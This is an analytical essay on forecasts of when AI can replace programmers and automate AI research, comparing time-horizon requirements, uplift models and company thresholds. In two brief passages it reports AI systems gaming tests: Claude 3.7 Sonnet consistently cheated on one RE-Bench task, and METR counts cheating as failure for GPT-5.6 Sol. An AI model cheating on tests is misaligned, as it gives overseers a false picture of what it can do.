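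The shorter figures deserve more weight than their place in the table suggests. Lifland and Jurkovic note that the contractor gap should shrink on long tasks, because someone who spends six months on a project is a newcomer for only a small part of it. The two factors may also overlap, since unfamiliar code can help make a task messy. But METR's testers were also slower than the best engineers for reasons besides unfamiliarity, and those may not fade with time.

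The underlying data include no tasks that take anywhere near six months, and none with more than eight features of messiness. If the success rate kept falling by 8 percentage points with each added feature, it would eventually drop below zero, so this linear trend can't hold for the messiest work.

### Why 80 percent

Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80 percent success rate by comparing an AI with the staff it would replace. They thought the required rate would be somewhat below 50 percent if the AI's abilities were as well-rounded as the staff's. The rate can be that low, even for a system that has to replace all the staff, because of how METR sets the length of a task.

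METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. Lifland and Jurkovic also require the AI to be at least as fast and cheap as a person. Suppose that ten people try a task, four fail, and the others finish in 5, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 16 hours. The geometric mean is 8.9 hours, and only three of the ten succeeded within that time. An AI exactly as good as these people would therefore succeed 30 percent of the time if it were limited to 8.9 hours.

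Even if nobody failed, the rate could be below 50 percent. When completion times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow attempts, half of the attempts take less time than the geometric mean. If the slow tail is less pronounced, the geometric mean falls below the median, so fewer than half of the attempts take less time than that.

A person who misses a time limit can often finish with more time, but Lifland and Jurkovic thought extra time would help the AI systems of early 2025 much less. They thought an AI with a 40 percent success rate at human cost and speed would reach only 45 to 50 percent with ten times as long, because it lacked some ability that the remaining tasks required. A company that replaced its staff with such an AI would have many tasks that never got done. For systems this uneven, they thought the required success rate might be above 90 percent.

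They expected a superhuman coder to be better at planning and correcting its own mistakes, and therefore more well-rounded, than the systems of 2025. So they lowered the success rate to 80%, which they wrote "seems roughly right" and which let them use the 80% horizons that METR already published. They didn't include uncertainty about the success rate, because a forecaster who prefers a different one can change the required horizon length.

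That is mathematically convenient, but the change can be large. On METR's typical curve, requiring 90 percent success on six-month tasks is equivalent to requiring 80 percent on tasks of about 15 months. Requiring only 50 percent success on six-month tasks is equivalent to requiring 80 percent on tasks of a little over one month. Lifland and Jurkovic discuss success rates from below 50 percent to above 90, which corresponds to at least a thirteenfold difference in task length.

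An 80 percent success rate could be enough for a company to manage without programmers if the AI can finish most of the remaining tasks with more time or another attempt. If it fails them every time, the work that depends on them stops, because there are no human colleagues to take over. GPT-5 consistently failed the same tasks, which suggests that agents in 2025 were still closer to the second case. The 80 percent requirement therefore relies on a forecast that AI abilities will become less uneven as horizons grow, and a horizon alone doesn't show whether they have.

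### Adding the difficulties separately

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method starts with a shorter horizon and adds time for each difficulty that METR's tasks leave out. Lifland gave this method significantly more weight because it explicitly accounts for the gaps between benchmarks and real work, while the first method accounts for them only through a longer horizon.

Lifland and Jurkovic start with RE-Bench, METR's collection of seven research engineering tasks for AI, such as making code for training a model run faster. They use five of the tasks, excluding one because an agent can succeed by luck if it makes enough attempts, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet consistently cheated on it. They forecast when an AI would reach an average score of 1.5, about what they think the best person could achieve with eight hours on each task.

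They guessed that such an AI would complete about 60% of eight-hour tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly 2.5 hours. It would then have to reach an 80% horizon of about a month on clearly specified projects with tests to check the work. They described a month as the low end for difficult coding projects, and expected the horizon to grow to about six months while AI systems overcame the remaining difficulties. But they used a range of 8 to 1,000 hours, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is only 89 hours, a little over two work-weeks.

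Each milestone includes everything in the earlier ones. The table gives the median number of months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress, with 80 percent intervals in brackets. The last column combines the views of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

| What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-month horizon at 80% on clearly specified projects | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
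| Large codebases: files totalling over 500,000 lines instead of 20,000 | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| The specialized projects of AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
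| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. These sums are only a guide, because the intervals are lopsided and the simulation assumes that if one step proves hard, the others probably will too, and that AI speeds up its own development. Still, reaching the time horizon accounts for less than half of the total in each forecast, and only about a sixth for the professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

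#### Where the estimates come from

For large codebases, Lifland and Jurkovic drew on METR's tasks, in which the amount of code grows roughly in proportion to the time a task takes. Lifland guessed that the increase in code was equivalent to a fourfold increase in task length, or two doublings of the horizon. At three months per doubling this would take six months, which he halved to three because the AI would not have to improve at anything else at the same time. FutureSearch objected that a real codebase could be much larger, and that an AI might have to understand a million lines to make the right change. Finding a fault in a large program may also be very hard even when the fix changes only a few lines.

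The largest disagreement is about missing feedback. On RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time. Agents did so about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. FutureSearch noted that much of the agents' performance came from adjusting the initial settings until the score improved, a strategy that fails when there is no score. FutureSearch also expected a real programmer's goals to depend on dozens of people whose preferences are unclear and keep changing.

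Jurkovic used METR's messiness data to estimate the same gap. On messy tasks shorter than an hour, the best success rate was about 60 percent, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached in February 2025. On less messy tasks of that length, a version of GPT-4 had passed 60 percent in November 2023, so performance on messy work was about 15 months behind. For tasks longer than an hour, he found a lag of seven months. He considered the longer tasks more representative, but the best success rate on the messy ones was only about 10 percent, so a few more or fewer successes could have changed the estimated lag a lot.

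Lifland's estimate depended more on intuition. He guessed how much harder work becomes without intermediate scores, how much of the gap between easily scored work and work that is very hard to evaluate this accounts for, and how much of that gap AI would already have closed by completing large projects. He gave each guess as a wide range and had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine them, which produced an estimate of 0.8 to 45 months. He said that progress on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected.

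The maintainers' rejections of AI code that had passed automatic tests, and Greenblatt's results on projects with easy checks, suggest that feedback is a major gap. They don't show whether the gap amounts to 3 months of progress or 18, but the longer estimates look more plausible than they would if agents did equally well whether or not the work was easy to check.

#### What the gaps imply for the horizon

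These months can also be converted into a horizon on METR's scale, because horizons keep growing while AI systems overcome the other difficulties. If an AI starts with a one-month horizon that doubles every 4.5 months (Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate at the time), the horizon METR would measure when the AI can replace the programmers depends on how long the remaining steps take. Leaving out speed and cost, Lifland estimates that these steps take 17.6 months, Jurkovic 10.6 and FutureSearch 48.4.

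| Forecaster | Implied 80% horizon on METR's scale | Requirement stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 15 work-months | 10 work-years |
| Jurkovic | 5 work-months | 1.5 work-months |
| FutureSearch | about 140 work-years | none |

Lifland's direct requirement is eight times as long as the one his gaps imply. Much of this difference may come from the human baseline. The gaps method assumes that top experts set the task times, while the direct method uses METR's slower testers. A factor of eight is within METR's range of 5 to 18. Jurkovic's two figures are harder to reconcile because his direct requirement is less than a third of the implied one, and adjusting for slower testers would widen the difference.

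The FutureSearch figure is surprising because none of the estimates behind it is longer than 18.3 months. When horizons grow exponentially, an extra four years of work on other skills turns a one-month horizon into one of more than a century. A forecaster may therefore give a very long required horizon because they expect the other skills to arrive late, even if they don't think programmers need to carry out century-long tasks. If doublings become faster at long horizons, as Lifland and Jurkovic thought fairly likely, the implied horizons would be even longer.

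### From 125 years to one

The December 2025 model still extended METR's trend to a required horizon, but its two main forecasters chose very different values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used a median of three years, while Lifland used 125 years. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo named the interpretation of horizons as a major uncertainty, asking whether a one-month horizon at 80% success is enough "Or do we need 100 years?"

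The table lists the requirements. Its last column compares each with METR's estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Median 80% horizon | Multiple of Mythos Preview's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, April 2025 | Superhuman coder, before cost and speed | 1.5 work-months | 80 |
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder, before cost and speed | 10 work-years | 6,500 |
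| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 3 work-years | 1,900 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 125 work-years | 81,000 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | 1 work-year | 650 |

Lifland's requirement had risen more than twelvefold, although the new milestone was no harder than the ability he had considered in April. Such long requirements are less extreme partly because Lifland expects growth to become faster than exponential once horizons reach years, so additional doublings would delay the date by less than they would on a steady trend.

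In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kwa, first author of METR's original paper, called three years or 125 years "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed about 125 years and said this was a large part of why his value was lower. Another reader defended very long horizons as a way to allow for tacit knowledge, which experienced staff have but nobody has written down.

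Kwa's objection concerns an easier milestone than the project's. Coding can stop holding up research while people still write some of the code, for example if AI does 90 percent of the coding and human programmers keep up with the rest. An automated coder has to work without any human programmers. A forecaster could consistently put the required horizon at one month for the first milestone and several years for the second.

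In April 2026 Kokotajlo reduced his requirement from three years to one. The only reason the AI Futures Project gives is "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", the Anthropic model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its update also notes that coding agents had become much more useful and popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The update lists no similar change in Lifland's requirement.

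### Kwa's 14 years

Kwa has proposed replacing horizons with uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he argues that time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine how its growth will change, and that even rough estimates of uplift would be more informative. His model assumes that people do only the tasks AI can't, and that the automated tasks take almost no time. If AI automates a fraction f of the work, then

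uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

An uplift of 2 therefore means AI has automated half the work. The model also assumes that the odds of automation, f/(1 − f), grow as a power of AI capability. Going from 50 to 73 percent automation is then as hard as going from 73 to 88 percent, and automation approaches 100 percent but never reaches it.

In a discussion of this model, Kwa used the same reasoning to challenge Lifland's median of 125 years. He took an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Project's website. This means that AI had automated 37.5 percent of the work, which gives odds of 0.6. He supposed that automation had been at most 20 percent a year earlier, which gives odds of at most 0.25. The odds had thus grown at least 2.4-fold while the time horizon grew about eightfold.

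Kwa considered 95 percent automation roughly equivalent to full automation of coding in the project's model. Reaching it requires the odds to rise from 0.6 to 19, a factor of about 32, which takes just under four more eightfold increases in the horizon. Kwa arrived at a required horizon of 14 years, which with these rounded figures corresponds to a starting horizon of nearly eight hours. Starting from METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, the required horizon would be about nine years.

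The method is an improvement in that it connects the required horizon to what AI has already done in practice, but its answer is extremely sensitive to the inputs. A member of the project replied that the website's figure was out of date and should have been 1.8. With that correction, the odds of automation at the start of 2026 would be 0.8, up by a factor of 3.2 in a year, and Kwa's calculation would give a required horizon of about 1.1 work-years instead of 14.

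| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Automation at the start of 2025 | Required horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 14 work-years |
| 1.8 | 20% | 1.1 work-years |
| 1.6 | 10% | 3 work-months |

All three rows assume the same starting horizon as Kwa's result. A change of 0.2 in the uplift cuts the required horizon by a factor of nearly 13. If AI had automated 10 percent of the work at the start of 2025, which is consistent with Kwa's "at most 20 percent", a horizon of three work-months would be enough.

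Kwa's calculation is therefore a reason to doubt 125 years, but it hardly supports 14 as an alternative, because neither uplift figure was measured. He called his own estimate, that AI was worth having 1.4 to 2.5 times as many workers, an educated guess. The corrected calculation comes close to the one year that Kokotajlo chose two months later, but the inputs are so uncertain that the agreement means little.

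It also mixes success rates. The project's requirement is an 80% horizon, but the starting point of five to eight hours is closer to the 50% horizons of the time. If 14 years is a 50% horizon, the equivalent 80% horizon is about three years, which is further from Lifland's value and almost the same as Kokotajlo's original one.

### How much of the requirement is guesswork

One criticism is that forecasters adjust the required horizon to fit their impressions, so METR's careful measurements make a guess look more precise than it is. Kwa made a version of this criticism, saying there was no real empirical basis for the claim that a horizon of about 125 years would be just enough to automate coding. The spread of forecasts gives him some support. Within a single year, medians from one small group of forecasters ranged from 1.5 months to 125 years, a factor of 1,000, with little direct evidence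 to choose between them.

The forecasters largely concede that they rely on guesswork. Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer in December 2025 that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, which they consider necessary because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The AI Futures Project likewise says that data support only some of its model's parameters, and it lets readers enter their own values. Someone who forecasts the automation of coding without naming a horizon relies on the same sort of judgement, and naming one at least lets others see where they disagree.

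Changing the requirement after seeing a new model can also be good reasoning. If a forecaster expects AI with a 12-hour horizon to do 20 percent of a company's coding and then finds that it does half, less work remains than the forecaster thought, so a shorter horizon may be enough for the rest. Before Opus 4.6 came out, another member of the project expected that using evidence about uplift would lower the requirement, because reports credited Claude Opus 4.5 with much more uplift than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

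The April revision is sound only if Opus 4.6 was more impressive than its measured horizon would suggest. The project also added the model's horizon to its data and cited recent models as a reason to assume a shorter doubling time. It is unclear from the update whether Kokotajlo was impressed by the same long coding tasks that raised the measured horizon or by the model's usefulness in everyday work. Only in the first case does his forecast count that evidence twice, once in a faster trend and once in a lower threshold.

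People's impressions of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic researchers claimed productivity gains of more than 100 percent, but contrasts it with a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them. A forecaster who lowers the required horizon because programmers report large gains could be overestimating AI's help in the same way.

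Both sides want better data on uplift. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate from a series of high-quality uplift studies, one every six months, and has said he would revise the model's parameters to fit such a trend. A member of his project doubted Kwa's claim that uplift would give much narrower forecasts, because so little was known about the current level of uplift or how it changes. After discussing it, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026.

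The data needed to convert a horizon into a speedup is difficult to collect. According to METR (2026), the conversion requires knowing how long a person spends writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons. METR suggests using screen recordings or detailed logs from programming tools. With enough of these records, a forecaster could estimate how much human work each doubling of the horizon eliminates, and extrapolate to the point where none is left.

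METR's task suite can't replace this kind of study. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, which is the bottom of the interval for Jurkovic's estimate, the one with the shortest median. Even a perfect measurement of a one-year horizon wouldn't show whether an AI with that horizon can replace a company's programmers. The definition of an automated coder suggests a more direct test, at least on a small scale, which would compare how far a team of programmers without AI and AI without programmers get on the same projects.

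## The horizon needed to automate AI research

A company that has replaced all its programmers with AI still needs people to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Some forecasters therefore set the milestone at automating all of AI research, including those decisions. They rarely specify a task length for it, and the evidence from inside AI companies conflicts on how close it is.

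### Why research might come first

AI research produces better AI. If AI does enough of this research, it could speed up its own improvement, and systems able to do most other jobs would arrive sooner than the trend under human researchers suggests. The automation of most jobs would then be one of the later effects of this change, so a forecaster who waits for it would date the change too late.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast of how AI might accelerate its own development, follows this reasoning. According to a forum summary by the blogger snewman, Davidson expects AI to contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. Taking this into account, he predicts a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80 percent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Snewman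 is more conservative about how much AI will speed up its own progress.

AI progress could accelerate well before AI replaces every researcher. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the danger from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the danger was very low but rejected the argument. METR thinks AI could still increase the rate of AI progress enormously if it did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only set the overall direction, so a threshold of full automation might come too late to serve as a warning.

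### Research taste

Such a system would lack research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Research taste matters because AI companies have limited computing power for experiments. Faster AI coding helps a company implement experiments sooner, but once its chips are all in use, the company can learn faster only by choosing better experiments.

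The AI Futures Project uses research taste to define its next milestone after the automated coder. A "superhuman AI researcher" can fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete. It must give a present-day AI company the research taste the company would have if all its human researchers were as skilled as its best one. The AI may use 1 percent of the company's computing power for this, and it must also qualify as an automated coder using 5 percent. Despite the name, it only has to match the best researcher. An earlier version of the milestone also required it to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

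This definition has no required time horizon. In the project's model, horizons help determine when the automated coder arrives, but after that the results depend on research taste and on how efficiently AI codes. Daniel Kokotajlo says the project currently uses a horizon to infer how well an AI selects experiments. He is uncomfortable with this and would rather infer it from coding uplift. With his settings, AI has the taste of a median AI company researcher by the time it makes coding about ten times as fast. He thinks that "sounds about right", but he is judging by intuition rather than data.

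Task length is a particularly poor measure of research taste. A senior researcher might take ten minutes to choose an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month. METR measures task length by human working time, so its curve would predict that current agents nearly always succeed at making this choice. METR's tasks also come with a fixed goal and a scoring rule, so they mostly test the work that follows such a choice.

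#### Evidence that taste is improving

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports several tests that leave progressively more of the research to AI. In the most constrained one, Claude must speed up code that trains a small model while passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

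In a second test, agents worked on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. A score of zero meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

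The third test comes closer to measuring research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

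Anthropic warns that the comparison was unfair because it deliberately picked moments when the person's choice could have been better. A score of 51 percent therefore does not mean that Opus 4.5 had the taste of an Anthropic researcher. The increase is more informative, though with 129 moments each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation, while taste may matter most in choosing which investigation to start.

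In all three tests, people set the goal or chose the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short of people at choosing goals, in both engineering and research. An agent could therefore have all the coding skill a project needs and still work on a question that isn't worth answering.

#### How much taste is needed

Anthropic replies that research taste may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude already does well. Even if Claude never acquired good taste, people could set the research directions, a small fraction of the work, while AI did the rest.

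If setting research directions is 5 percent of the work and AI does everything else almost instantly, each person can direct 20 times as much research. But 20 times as many experiments require far more computing power, and if the company doesn't have it, someone must decide which experiments to drop. As AI automates more of the other work, the results depend more on those decisions.

### The thresholds that companies use

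OpenAI had set itself the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. The intern has to be able to do clearly specified research tasks that people assign to it, some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.)

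Anthropic has used several thresholds, including a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. For another threshold, in the February risk report, it considered whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with only modest improvements to the model's tools. The model had already scored near the top on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

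METR considered the survey weak evidence. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so a respondent who thought replacement had a 45 percent chance gave the same answer as one who thought it impossible. Five of the 16 respondents first chose a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. In the end, 15 gave the lowest answer and one never directly answered the question. METR also noted that respondents could tell from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to rule the threshold out, which may have influenced their answers.

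Anthropic's most detailed measure is its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI does everything from finding the problem to putting the solution into use, with no human involvement.

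| Threshold | Task length | Success rate | What people still do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Up to a few days | Not stated | Direct the work | OpenAI declared it reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | Not stated | Not stated | Supervise | Goal for March 2028 |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher | A whole job | As good as a new employee | Manage it like an employee | Not reached by Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic |
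| Anthropic's doubling of progress | None | None | Not specified | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
| AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher | None | Taste as good as the best researcher's | Nothing | Forecast only |

Only OpenAI's intern has a task length that could be plotted on METR's chart, but it has no stated success rate. A system could be said to "carry out" three-day tasks whether it completes them one time in ten or nearly every time. OpenAI's own data give some idea of which is closer.

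### What agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It included only tasks whose outcome it could determine. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 and stood at about 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours and 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

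In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam interprets OpenAI's results as an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The two success rates above are consistent with this. If each applies to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, a curve of the kind METR uses gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same curve predicts success on about 17% of tasks that take three working days. OpenAI's intern may well complete some tasks that take a few days, but by these figures it would fail at most of them.

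Even these rates include tasks that agents completed with human help. Over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that share applies to the 35% success rate, agents completed fewer than 18% of those tasks unaided, which suggests an unaided 50% horizon of less than an hour.

Neither figure is a time horizon in METR's sense, because nobody timed people doing the tasks. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates on tasks of a given length will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could bias the result in either direction, since some of the most important research tasks have no clear outcome for months.

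OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, and that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at public prices. Yet high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. This fits the view that people still supply the taste, although planning would account for few of the words in any case, because a decision takes few words to express.

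Anthropic's figures are considerably more favourable. It reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks set by the company's engineers rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. A Claude model again judged the sessions, counting one as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. "Open-ended" describes how vague a task was, not how long it would take. In one example, Claude took about two hours to find out why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, a diagnosis that would normally take two to three days.

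#### Claude "leads" 26 percent

By August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the company's index. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July, which it grouped into categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

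An obvious weakness of the index is that a company's own model rates its own contribution. The index is also sensitive to where the boundary between levels lies. If much of the work was already close to AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of it into AL4 within six months. The rise is informative about how Anthropic works, but it doesn't mean that AI's contribution grew 26-fold.

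AI can lead a quarter of the work without coming close to doubling the pace of progress, because people still supervise the tasks it leads and other tasks may hold up the research. AI could also cause most of an acceleration without doubling the pace. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a later METR report, which found that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Even at that share, progress would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier pace for AI's contribution alone to double it. METR relied on Anthropic's private data and internal measure of capability, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

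### Were tens of hours the right threshold?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research only once horizons reached tens of hours. In February 2026, METR's 50% horizon for the strongest model was about 12 hours, and Claude led less than 1 percent of Anthropic's research. The horizon was at least 16 hours by May, and Claude's share had reached 26 percent by August. If a quarter of the work at AL4 counts as substantial, the expectation was about right.

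A horizon of tens of hours on METR's tasks seems to correspond to a few hours on the work that researchers delegate. METR's most cautious estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts cheating as failure, was 11.3 hours. That is about five times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's research tasks, even though those tasks included human help. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's researchers used several models over the period.

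This supports a threshold in the tens of hours for AI that takes over much of the execution of research. It provides little evidence about the horizon at which AI could also choose what to research, because neither company has reported agents doing that, and the ability to complete well-specified tasks of any length doesn't obviously imply that they could.

### Measuring uplift instead

If task length is a poor guide to research automation, forecasters could extrapolate uplift instead, as Thomas Kwa proposes. His February 2026 model for METR has 8 parameters, none of which is a time horizon, compared with 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model.

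#### Kwa's model

In Kwa's model, f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, and people do only the rest, so automating 99 percent multiplies effective labour by 100. The model does not separate coding from research taste. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning programmers do, and ignores the later, superhuman kind.

Two equations drive the forecast. The first gives the odds of automation:

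f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

C is the company's computing power and S is the efficiency of its software, so C × S is its "effective compute". E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly further progress turns into automation. The second equation gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power help, and β represents how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. The equations form a loop because better software automates more tasks, which increases the labour available to improve the software.

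A rough calculation of the date can start from the assumption that AI had automated 37.5 percent of tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. His range for v implies that getting from 50 to 73 percent takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the middle of the range for 1/v, getting from 37.5 to 99 percent takes about two million times as much. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold increase. At that constant pace, a two-million-fold increase takes about 5.7 years and ends in late 2031. The full model also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029, diminishing returns and help from AI, and its median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032.

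Even without full automation, Kwa expects most simulations to show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, which he calls "clearly transformative AI". His argument therefore doesn't require AI to surpass the best researchers or horizons to grow faster than exponentially, but it does require the relationship between effective compute and automation to hold for the last tasks. If those tasks depend on a kind of taste that AI acquires much more slowly, automation could stall well below 99 percent.

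#### From automation to faster progress

Kwa's equations can also be used to compare thresholds that otherwise seem unrelated. Because α is small (about 0.1 to 0.35 on his assumptions), a large increase in labour produces a much smaller increase in progress when computing power stays the same. The last column of the table shows the immediate effect on the pace of software progress.

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour | Pace of software progress |
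|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 1.03 to 1.11 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.07 to 1.27 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 1.15 to 1.62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.26 to 2.24 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1.58 to 5.01 times |

Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to automate between 86 and 99.9 percent of the tasks. Anthropic's doubling is therefore a much higher threshold than automating a majority of research work, and on some assumptions it is higher than Kwa's 99 percent. The 26 percent of work that Claude leads is not f, since AI also saves time on work it doesn't lead. But even if AI had automated three quarters of the tasks, progress at Anthropic might speed up by only 15 to 60 percent.

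#### Is uplift easier to measure?

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubted that forecasts based on uplift would be much narrower than those based on horizons, but found it more plausible that they would be similar or slightly narrower. He also thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99 percent automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output. His main uncertainty was whether the remaining work would be as easy to automate as the first part.

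The figures since then suggest uplift is still poorly measured. Kwa assumed that AI had raised effective labour by a factor of 1.33 to 2 in January 2026. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research employees, whose median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without AI. In Kwa's model, a fourfold increase means AI had automated 75 percent of the work, about 1.8 years ahead of the middle of his January range. The employees had early access to an unusually strong model, so some of the gap may be real, but Anthropic expects the true uplift was lower.

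Experiments would be more reliable than opinions, but they have become harder to run. In a randomized trial, researchers compare how long developers take on tasks with and without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers now refuse to take part, or withhold tasks they expect AI to speed up, because they don't want to do that work without it. The trial then misses the tasks on which AI helps most. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they get done. METR concludes that recent AI speeds developers up materially, but that this method can't measure by how much.

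Kwa suggests several other sources, including lists of the tasks that AI takes over each year and tests of older models on the work that people now give to newer ones. Testing the model on past data probably won't work, since AI automated very little research before 2025. Uplift is still the better concept for this milestone, because it measures the effect that makes research automation important. But METR can measure a horizon on the day a model comes out, without waiting to see how an organization uses the model.

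### How strong the feedback is

Research automation deserves its special place among the milestones only if faster AI research leads to still faster AI research. Naam estimates from the best current data that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each improvement in AI leads to further improvements a tenth to a fifth as large, all the later improvements together add only 11 to 25 percent to the original gain.

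In Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability yields a smaller speedup than the last, and that faster progress will need exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more, and they conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

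The AI Futures Project's model gives less pessimistic results for the loop, but it doesn't assume an explosion. It simulates what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of AI's uplift to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before, so the loop would gradually slow. In 38 percent of simulations, each doubling would take less time than the last. The result depends on how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than average researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how fast new ideas become harder to find.

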